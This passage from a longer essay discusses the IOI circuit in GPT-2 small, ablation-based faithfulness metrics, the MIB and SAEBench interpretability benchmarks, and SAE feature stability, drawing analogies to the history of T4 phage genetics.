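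Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on an ABC prompt, which is the same prompt with three unrelated names. Then they reran the IOI prompt, replacing one head's activations with those from the ABC prompt only along its direct connections to the output, and held all other heads at their original values. If the logit difference dropped, the head contributed directly to the answer. They next looked for heads that influence where those heads attend, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

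| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | give the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
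| Name mover heads | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its probability |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | lower the probability of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | take over when the name movers are ablated |

Head 5 in layer 5, which the tutorial identifies as an induction head, is one of the four here. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the tutorial's patching showed information moving to the end of the sentence.

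When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads had begun to do the same job. They selected eight of these backup heads using a threshold they call arbitrary. That threshold may be why the workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads in seven classes and the final paper gives 26, though neither abstract explains the change. The classes in the final paper add up to 26.

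### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test whether these heads account for the behaviour, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour remained. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over ABC prompts from the same template. This keeps the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but erases which name occurred twice. They didn't use zeros because zero is an arbitrary value that later parts of the model may not be able to handle, and because it gave noisy results. They didn't ablate the MLPs, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

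Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference with only the given components intact. The first test, faithfulness, asks whether the circuit performs about as well as the model, so the difference

|F(M) − F(C)|

should be small. It was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough, each of them alone is faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same components. For every subset K of the circuit,

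|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is one of the two redundant circuits, the model still works without it and the supposed circuit doesn't, which exposes the omission. Nobody can check every subset of 26 heads at every position, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes, and subsets that a search algorithm chose to make the difference as large as possible. The circuit did well on the first two, but the search found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

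Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. For each component v, there should be a set K of other components such that removing v clearly changes the logit difference once K has been removed. Every component passed, but for some the change was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its average logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit. It scored much worse on the completeness tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. Comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have favoured the poorer explanation.

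### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and changed the test. They list six choices behind any such ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what to put in their place
- at which token positions
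- whether to destroy the signal in a good prompt or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They compared seven earlier papers, and no two of them had made the same six choices.

The second choice alone changed the IOI result a great deal. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of heads and connections but ablated only heads, so the heads in the circuit could still exchange information over connections that the circuit leaves out, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the score rose from 87 percent to nearly 150 percent, according to their blog post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. A score above 100 percent means the isolated circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. The circuit therefore imitates the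 model less well under this test, which matches the stated circuit more closely.

Changes that seemed even more minor also affected the score. It fell when the researchers used activations from a single ABC prompt (resampling) instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Prompts that mention the subject first scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first. The score also rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used only around seven per template. In the blog post, Miller and colleagues report that they could reproduce the 87 percent with about four prompts, and suspect that an oversight in the original code kept the number so small.

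The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on the real data as well. On single prompts the score sometimes exceeded 10,000 percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. The spread was wide even without such outliers, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

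A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the ablation baseline. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B, which recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, scored well above chance with mean ablation and zero with resampling. Averaging over athletes removes the information about who the athlete is, so even a fully ablated model guesses right a third of the time. Resampling inserts an athlete from a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The original study was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full circuit, so the zero does not refute it.

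Miller and colleagues argue that more than one of these ablations can be right, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include whatever supplies it. An average over ABC prompts leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. A reader of the blog post pointed out that an average over ordinary web text would act much like setting activations to zero, and the authors agreed. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description unless the author specifies which texts were averaged.

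Miller and colleagues support this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the characters' positions, which are the same in every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. An earlier test of three circuit-finding algorithms had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and had all three algorithms ablate connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly, which shows that the earlier test had partly measured the mismatch between the two procedures.

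I think the 87 and 150 percent figures measure different things about the same circuit, much as plaque counts on two hosts measure different things about the same phage.

 

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses one kind of ablation for every circuit it compares, so the sizes are comparable within the paper. Switching to mean ablation would have changed the results, since circuits for completing Python documentation then scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets activations to zero, then repeats its main experiments with averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cautions that finding a significant effect with one baseline and not with another does not prove that the effect differs between them. When the paper compared the baselines directly, it found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests.

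The search for a circuit is just as sensitive as the test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), one algorithm found a different circuit when only the names in the IOI prompts were changed. Another found a different circuit when it visited the heads of a layer in a different order. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small and got many different IOI circuits.

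### Agreed conditions in MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the closest thing to agreed conditions. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model stores a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose two heavily studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions that hardly anyone had studied. The second track also includes a set of questions about cities.

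The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. GPT-2 small can do only one of the tasks, IOI, on which it scored 92 percent. It scored 6 percent on the simpler multiple-choice questions and 10 percent or less on everything else.

MIB holds fixed the source of replacement activations, the choice that caused the problems described above. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, and the scoring replaces activations with those from the counterfactual. Researchers develop methods on public data and submit the results for scoring on a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects.

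For circuits, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference, N is the whole model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Since a larger circuit usually scores better, Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and plot the curve. One measure is the area under the curve, which rewards components that help the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards a close match to the model, including parts that hurt its performance. For the second, lower is better.

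On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 on this second measure. A fast approximation to patching every connection scored 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages. The scoring also used counterfactuals, so this does not show that averages are worse in general. MIB lets researchers compare methods under one kind of ablation without settling which kind is best, just as strain B did not have to be the best host.

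Patching every connection exactly scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small, the best result for that model, but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method. The most reliable method overall was a refined approximation from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small and 0.02 on Qwen-2.5.

The second track tests whether a researcher can change one variable and get the predicted answer. Suppose a model computes 17 + 25 and stores whether to carry a one in part of its activations. If the researcher replaces that part with the same part from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method did this well. Results in Gemma-2 were at chance, so the model may not have such a variable.

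Methods did better at finding where a model represents the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In Gemma-2, directions trained with labels for that variable gave the predicted answer 77 percent of the time, averaged over layers. Selecting single units gave it 63 percent of the time, and selecting SAE features from Gemma Scope 51 percent. The trained directions had an advantage because they were trained for this purpose. The comparison between single units and SAE features is fairer, and the SAE features did worse. Few people could have established this from separate papers, each with its own prompts and scores.

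### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers had mostly judged a new SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench has eight measures, including whether a language model can predict from a feature's label when the feature is active, and whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the same layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, so the SAEs differed mainly in type.

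The traditional measure predicted the others poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested dictionaries, were slightly worse at reconstructing activations but did best on five of the eight measures. On one of the main measures, that advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the measure to work, and they based their main comparisons on Gemma.

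### Rerunning the experiments

Agreed conditions help little if the code doesn't run. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reruns interpretability experiments and checks them against a list of questions. They applied it to 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, half of them replications of established papers, and the other ten were human-written repositories.

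More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often a missing package or a mismatch in the dimensions of the activations. The system found at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support, in 80 percent of them. These rates make the projects sound worse than they were, because a single failed check was enough to count, and a check had to pass in all three runs. Only a third of the projects were human work, so the rates are weak evidence about the published literature. Human experts agreed with more than 80 percent of the system's judgments, but the experts were three of the authors, and only one of them assessed each project.

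Rerunning an experiment can change the result of a comparison. An AI agent had replicated work on a circuit that predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's. All three reruns gave 0.72, and the agent had used only a subset of the examples. A rival circuit with a score of 0.70 would have looked better than this one if compared with the first number, but worse if compared with the second.

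### When the agreed measure is a bad one

A field that settles on a measure early may choose a bad one, and researchers will then spend their time improving the wrong number. Faithfulness scores seem especially prone to this problem. A commenter on the blog post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that someone who ablates many parts of a large network at once can get almost any result by choosing parts whose effects cancel out.

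The worry has already come true for SAEBench. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different seeds. Scores on the best measures hardly changed. On one version of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart. SAEBench's designers had required every measure to be reproducible, and with a fixed seed it is, but fixing the seed hid the variation between runs.

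Two measures had a worse fault. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact, and spurious correlation removal checks whether removing a few features can rid a classifier of a bias. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either measure. Matryoshka SAEs had outperformed other SAEs on five measures, including these two, so that finding now has less support, though they still lead on the other three.

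Both benchmarks' designers expected problems like this. Mueller and colleagues write that no choice of measure is perfect and call MIB a "living benchmark" that should add new methods as the field advances. They included little-studied tasks partly because researchers who all work on the same task may get better only at that task. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their eight measures into one score and invite others to add more measures.

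This is a reasonable reply, but each time a benchmark changes its measures, older results can't be compared with newer ones until someone runs the old methods again. Shared models make that much less work. Chanin could test the measures on public SAEs that everyone else had used, and anyone with a better measure can apply it to the same ones. Similarly, when Delbrück replaced resistance patterns with antibody tests as a sign of kinship between phages, nobody had to start again with new viruses, because everyone had the same seven phages. It is therefore safer to agree early on the models than on the measures.

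## Cumulative results: how later work builds on earlier work

A cumulative result takes an earlier result as an input and would fail if the earlier one were wrong. Readers can check whether a paper reports one by supposing that the earlier result is false and seeing whether the later one still holds. If somebody had measured the tail of T5 wrongly, Luria's measurement of T5's latent period would still stand. The two results are about the same phage, but neither depends on the other, and even a hundred such results would not be cumulative.

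A citation alone doesn't show that a paper builds on earlier work, because researchers also cite work they don't rely on. A replication alone doesn't count either, because it tests the earlier result without using it. But later work can build on materials as well as published statements. Anyone who uses a mapped mutant, for example, relies on the map. In *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955), Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had turned to biology, thanked Hershey and A. H. Doermann for stocks of mutants they had already mapped.

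### From T2 to T4

By 1968 T4 was the most intensely studied phage, "by accident initially, but increasingly by choice", according to Edgar and Wood in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life*. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* attributes this focus on T4 largely to two projects that happened to use it: Benzer's work on rII, a small region of the phage's DNA, and a collection of mutants that Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar made at Caltech. The phage agreement covered T2 just as much as T4, so it doesn't explain why T4 became the more studied of the two.

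The first project began with a discovery in T2. In 1948 Hershey and Raquel Rotman described r mutants, which make larger plaques with sharper edges than the normal phage does. In 1954 Benzer noticed that one set of them, the rII mutants, cannot reproduce in bacteria that carry a dormant phage called λ (lambda). He then switched from T2 to T4 "for technical reasons", according to *Bacteriophage T4 and Our Present Concept of the Gene* (Doermann, 1971).

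Benzer could now use two hosts to tell normal T4 from rII mutants. Normal T4 grows both on strain B and on strain K, which carries λ, while an rII mutant grows only on B. A researcher can therefore raise mutants on B and plate them on K, where only normal particles form plaques, and so find one normal particle among a hundred million mutants. The phage workers' most sensitive genetic test thus depended on a strain that was not the agreed host and that carried λ, a kind of phage the agreed set left out.

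### A map made of yes-or-no answers

Benzer used the two hosts to find out whether two mutations overlap. He infected cells of B with two rII mutants at once and plated the offspring on K. When two phages multiply in one cell, some offspring inherit part of their DNA from each parent. If the mutations damage different places, a few offspring get the undamaged version of both places and make plaques, but none can if the mutations overlap.

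With enough of these answers, researchers can put the mutations in order. Suppose a stretch of DNA has seven parts, a to g, and three mutants lack a–c, c–e and e–g. The first two mutants can't produce normal offspring together because both lack c. The last two can't because both lack e, but the first and last can. Researchers can therefore work out, without measuring any distances, that the c–e deletion lies between the other two.

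Benzer (1959), in *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, reported such crosses for 145 mutants, which he had selected from about 2,000. He kept only mutants that never reverted to normal, since a reverted mutant makes plaques on K that look like the product of a cross. All the results fitted on a single line. With n mutants, the chance that random answers could be arranged to fit a line is at most

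(n!)² / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

For one family of 19 mutants, this comes to about 10⁻¹⁷. Benzer pointed out that the calculation only rules out random data. A structure with a branch might still look like a line if no mutation reached partway into the branch from outside. At first he had only two mutants that tested this for one half of the region and none for the other, but he found three more for each half before the paper went to print.

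### The complementation test

The map shows where mutations lie, but not where one gene ends and the next begins. To find this boundary, Benzer infected strain K with two rII mutants at once, neither of which can grow there alone. If the mutants are damaged in different genes, each supplies the function that the other lacks, and the cell bursts. If both are damaged in the same gene, the function is still missing and practically no cells burst. As a control, he put both mutations into one phage and added a normal phage, and with this combination the cells always burst.

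The rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Any A mutant complemented any B mutant, while pairs from the same group were essentially inactive. On the map, every A mutation lay to the left of a certain point and every B mutation to the right. A few mutants failed to complement either group, and their mutations extended across that point. Benzer called each of the two units a cistron, which is close to what biologists now mean by a gene.

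Complementation and recombination tests measure different things. The mutations r164 and r638 lie so close together that they rarely recombine, yet cells of K burst when infected with both mutants. The mutants r164 and r168 can recombine to produce normal offspring on B, but practically no cells of K burst when infected with both. Because the tests differ, their agreement on where the boundary lies is good evidence for the two genes.

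Another laboratory needs only strain K and a known mutant from each group to classify a new rII mutant. If the new mutant complements the A mutant but not the B mutant, its damage is in gene B. The researcher can then narrow down its position by crossing it with mutants that lack known stretches of DNA. She doesn't have to judge how similar two mutants look, or persuade anyone else to accept her judgment. The test is less reliable for "leaky" mutants, which grow a little on K, and Benzer excluded the seriously leaky ones.

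Benzer used this kind of mapping to assign more than 2,400 further mutants to 308 sites in the two genes, according to Doermann. One site in gene B accounted for 517 of about 1,600 spontaneous mutants, while many sites turned up only once or twice. He estimated from the number of rare sites that at least 120 more sites remained to be found. He could make this estimate only because he could tell when two separately isolated mutants had damage at the same site.

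### From the map to the genetic code

In 1961 Francis Crick, Leslie Barnett, Sydney Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin used part of gene B to work out how DNA specifies proteins. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and a protein is a chain of amino acids. Crick and his colleagues started with a mutant in which a chemical had probably added or removed one base. If cells read the bases in groups of three from a fixed starting point, such a change should cause them to misread every group after it.

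A sentence of three-letter words behaves the same way. If "SHE PUT THE BOX OUT" loses its H, it becomes "SEP UTT HEB OXO UT". Adding an X a little further along gives "SEP UTT XHE BOX OUT", and the last two words are right again. In the phage, a second mutation close to the first could likewise restore growth on K. Crick and his colleagues labelled the first kind of change plus and the opposite kind minus, without knowing which was the addition.

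They then combined changes of the same sign. All 14 combinations of two remained mutant, but five combinations of three pluses and one of three minuses grew like normal phage. Three additions or three removals restore the correct grouping, so the group size had to be three or a multiple of three.

This conclusion would have failed if Benzer had been wrong about gene B. The changes can cancel out only if they lie in the same gene and the garbled stretch between them matters little. The evidence that this stretch matters little was r1589, a mapped mutant that lacks that part of gene B but still has a working B function. *Evolution of temperate pathogens* also notes that the work on the code depended on the difference between the two hosts.

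The theory also predicted that in a phage with one plus and one minus mutation, a whole string of amino acids should be different, not just two. Nobody had isolated the rII proteins, so the geneticist George Streisinger and his colleagues tested the prediction in T4's lysozyme, an enzyme they could obtain in milligram amounts. They found the altered string. By then, research that began with large plaques in T2 had led to the structure of the genetic code, although it had changed phages once and genes once.

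### The Epstein–Edgar mutants

The rII genes were convenient partly because T4 can grow on B without them. Most interesting genes are essential, so a mutation in one kills the phage, and researchers can't cross dead phages. Epstein and Edgar got round this in 1960 with conditional-lethal mutants, which grow under one set of conditions and fail under another. Temperature-sensitive mutants fail at a temperature that normal phages tolerate. *Amber Mutants of Bacteriophage T4D* (2012) reports that amber mutants grow nearly normally on a strain called CR63 but make no plaques on B, and it includes complementation tests of these mutants.

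A researcher can therefore grow a mutant on one host and use the other to see what goes wrong without the gene. If cells of B burst and release only tails, the mutant lacks something needed to make heads. If B cells infected with two amber mutants release new phage, the mutations are in different genes. Both tests work for any gene that the phage needs, whereas Benzer's covered only a few percent of its DNA.

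By 1968 researchers had identified about 80 of the roughly 150 genes they thought T4 had. Edgar and Wood and their students used mutants of these genes to build the phage in a test tube. They broke open cells infected with different mutants, mixed the parts and got infectious phage. They could reproduce at least 15 steps of the assembly this way. Heads, tails and tail fibres form separately, and the fibres attach only after head and tail have joined. If the researchers had assigned a mutant to the wrong gene, they would also have assigned the assembly step it blocked to the wrong gene.

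Epstein and Edgar's group shared the collection freely, and other laboratories could add to the same map. Stahl, Edgar and Steinberg published a version of it in *The Linkage Map of Bacteriophage T4* (1964). The amber paper didn't appear in a journal until 2012, half a century after researchers began using the mutants. Genes identified in that period keep their numbers on the map based on T4's DNA sequence, and *From Host to Phage Metabolism* reports that making that map depended on the early mutants.

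Researchers lost little of the earlier work on T2 when they switched to T4. The two phages share about 85 percent of their genomes, and biologists had tended to treat T2, T4 and T6 as one organism when discussing their findings. The 1944 agreement helped because it made T4 one of the few phages everyone already had. But T4 became the standard because it had the best genetic map and mutants, so each new result increased the disadvantage of working on another phage.

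### The IOI circuit as an answer key

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small is the obvious place to look for a similar chain. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most replicated task in its field. Replicating a result isn't the same as building on it, so we also need to know what later researchers took from the circuit and whether their work depended on the circuit being correct.

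Wang and colleagues had found the circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several such studies had followed the same three steps. In each, the researchers chose a behaviour with suitable prompts and a measure, decided what to count as a component, and then removed unnecessary connections by patching. The third step was slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC.

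ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the next-token probabilities move from those of the intact model. The measure, KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If G is the whole model and H is what remains of it so far, ACDC removes a connection when

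D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. With τ at 0.01, a connection goes if removing it raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.204, and stays if the divergence rises to 0.230. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

To test ACDC, Conmy and colleagues treated the circuits found by hand for IOI and four other tasks as the correct answers. In one run on IOI, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. On another GPT-2 small task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC did better on IOI overall than two older methods, but it failed in some settings, and Conmy and colleagues call it "not robust". Its poor results on two small models built from known programs reflected the kind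 of mismatch between ablations that Miller and colleagues later examined.

These scores would be meaningless if the IOI circuit listed the wrong heads. They also can't be used to correct the circuit, because if ACDC found a head that Wang and colleagues had missed, the scoring would count it as an error. The choice of backup heads was also partly arbitrary, so a method could miss some of them and still be right about how the model does the task.

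Later work checks new search methods against the same hand-found heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses SAEs to predict which heads belong to a circuit, then compares the prediction with the hand-found heads. Its final output is still a set of heads, so the comparison tests a new search method but doesn't redescribe the circuit in terms of features. *CircuitKIT* compares the top heads from six algorithms with the same classes of heads, using 256 prompts to find the heads and another 256 to evaluate them. It uses GPT-2 small because the circuit was established there and because all six algorithms fit comfortably in memory at that size. Researchers have thus used the IOI circuit to learn more about search methods than about the circuit itself.

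### What the negative heads were doing

The circuit's two negative name mover heads were a puzzle because they lower the probability of the right name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which leaves more for "war". In IOI, the right answer is a name that has already occurred, so the same behavior makes the model less likely to predict it.

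McDougall and colleagues tested this in several ways. They sampled places in web text where the head most improved the model's predictions, and found that 80 percent were cases of copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights. For about 85 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For about 96 percent, when the model predicts the token, the head attends most strongly to that same token. Both weight checks use idealized inputs, so they show what the head is disposed to do but not how often it does it.

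The main test was an ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues compared the damage with that from ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − (damage when copy suppression remains / damage when nothing remains)

Damage here means the average KL divergence from the intact model. The result was 76.9 percent. The test used an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. The paper doesn't explain precisely when the head becomes active or how strongly.

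This work also revised Wang and colleagues' explanation that ablating the three name movers does so little harm because of backup heads. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total rise. With the name movers gone, there was less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads did less harm. The backup heads respond by a different mechanism, which copy suppression doesn't explain.

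Of the two figures, only the 39 percent is a cumulative result in the strict sense, because it would mean little if Wang and colleagues had picked the wrong name movers. The 76.9 percent comes from web text and the head's own weights, so it would still hold if the IOI circuit were wrong. Wang and colleagues supplied the question and the head's location, so McDougall and colleagues didn't have to search 144 heads for one that behaved oddly.

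### Inside a single head

The IOI circuit treats each head as one part with one job. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, questioned this by splitting the weights of each head and MLP into singular directions. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which looks for one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are at right angles to each other, as are the u's, and σ gives the strength of each piece. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied each strength by a number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to push as many of them as possible towards 0 while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

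On IOI, keeping about 9 percent of the directions gave a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original and lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70. On the task with years, removing 95 percent of the directions gave an exact-match score of only 0.33, so their phrase "minimal impact" is generous.

Using Wang and colleagues' classes of heads, they found that heads in the known circuit kept several directions, while heads outside it kept almost none. They then looked inside head 6 in layer 9, one of the name movers. One of its directions separates names from actions, averaging 3.52 on names and −4.44 on words like "went". Another is high on names, often more so at the first mention. For example, "Kevin" gets 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. A third mostly marks the first token of the text. "Name mover" would then be a label for several operations, only some of which involve names.

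The evidence for these separate functions is weaker than the evidence for copy suppression. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful operations. They label the directions mostly by observing where each one is active, and they say they have not fully worked out what each one causes. If the labels are correct, the IOI circuit still identifies which heads matter but describes what they do too coarsely.

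Three years of work on the circuit therefore produced real corrections, but most later papers build directly on the 2022 paper rather than on each other. For example, McDougall and colleagues did not need ACDC, nor did Ahmad and colleagues rely on copy suppression. In phage research, by contrast, the lysozyme experiment depended on the theory of the genetic code, which depended on the rII map.

### Features as a common map

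SAEs might supply what the IOI work lacks, because anyone can look up a numbered feature much as a phage worker looked up a gene. But a T4 gene is still the same gene when another laboratory finds it with new mutants. For features to work like this, two people who train SAEs on the same model should find the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features for one MLP of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs trained with a penalty on the coefficients agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, even at the same level of activity.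 Qwen-Scope's SAEs are of the second, less stable kind.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reports that its training runs were robust to two different seeds. Two runs can produce equally good SAEs with different features, just as two seeds of Pythia can have the same score and give different answers.

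In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. When they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had missed something. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many features split into others, such as a feature for Einstein that split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger SAE is therefore more complete, but its features are not the smallest units.

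Even the 30 percent depends on what counts as the same feature. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both pairs span the same plane, and each direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its best match in the other pair. The two SAEs share both features if the cutoff for a match is 0.7, and neither if it is 0.9.

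Something like this seems to happen in real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and were mostly active on rare, superficial patterns in the text. But they came from small subspaces that did reappear across seeds, so they were not just noise. Each SAE had divided the same subspaces into different features.

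This makes the disagreement between seeds less damaging than it looks from the 30 percent figure. A researcher could build a map from the stable features and treat the rest as regions with no fixed subdivision, but she would still need a rule for when two features are similar enough to count as the same. A published feature set gives everyone shared labels, but researchers have no agreed test of whether a feature in one set is the same as a feature in another.

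One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that the first part of its dictionary can reconstruct the activations on its own. This should help keep broad features from splitting as the dictionary grows. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because Matryoshka SAEs did well on SAEBench, but none of the benchmark's measures tests whether training with another seed produces the same features.

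The other remedy is for everyone to use one public dictionary. This removes disagreement between seeds, because nobody trains a second SAE. Researchers can test, relabel and build on feature 6159 of a particular Qwen-Scope SAE for as long as the file exists. Phage workers did much the same when they all used T4 without asking whether it was the best phage. But they could check a new mutant against T4's genes without relying on a learned dictionary, while a result about feature 6159 may depend on how one training run happened to divide up the activations. A shared dictionary can also divide the activations into the wrong features, as the weak results for Gemma Scope features on MIB suggest.

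The feature swaps that Leask and colleagues made between SAEs are probably the closest equivalent to a complementation test. If one feature can replace another without loss, the two have the same function in that SAE. Benzer's cells usually either burst or didn't, but a swap makes the reconstruction somewhat better or worse, and researchers have not yet agreed on how much worse it can get before the swap counts as a failure.

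## Generality: whether a finding in one model holds in another

The IOI circuit is a list of attention heads in one trained model, and feature 6159 is a direction in one SAE's dictionary. Most researchers study GPT-2 small to learn about language models in general, so they need a reason to think their findings hold in other models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what grounds researchers could have for saying which other models share a circuit found in GPT-2.

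Trott is a cognitive scientist, and his own field has a similar problem. Psychologists can't test every human being, so they test a sample and draw conclusions about a population. Interpretability researchers also study a few models and hope to learn about many, but they haven't agreed on what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. A finding may hold when one of these changes but not when another does, so whether it generalizes is a separate question for each.

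### What makes two circuits the same

Researchers looking for a circuit in a second model first have to decide what would count as finding it. They can't match heads by number, because swapping heads 3 and 7 of a layer, along with all their weights, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Nothing in training therefore favours putting a given job in head 3. Trott proposes five axes on which components of two models can correspond. He thinks induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, correspond well on four of them.

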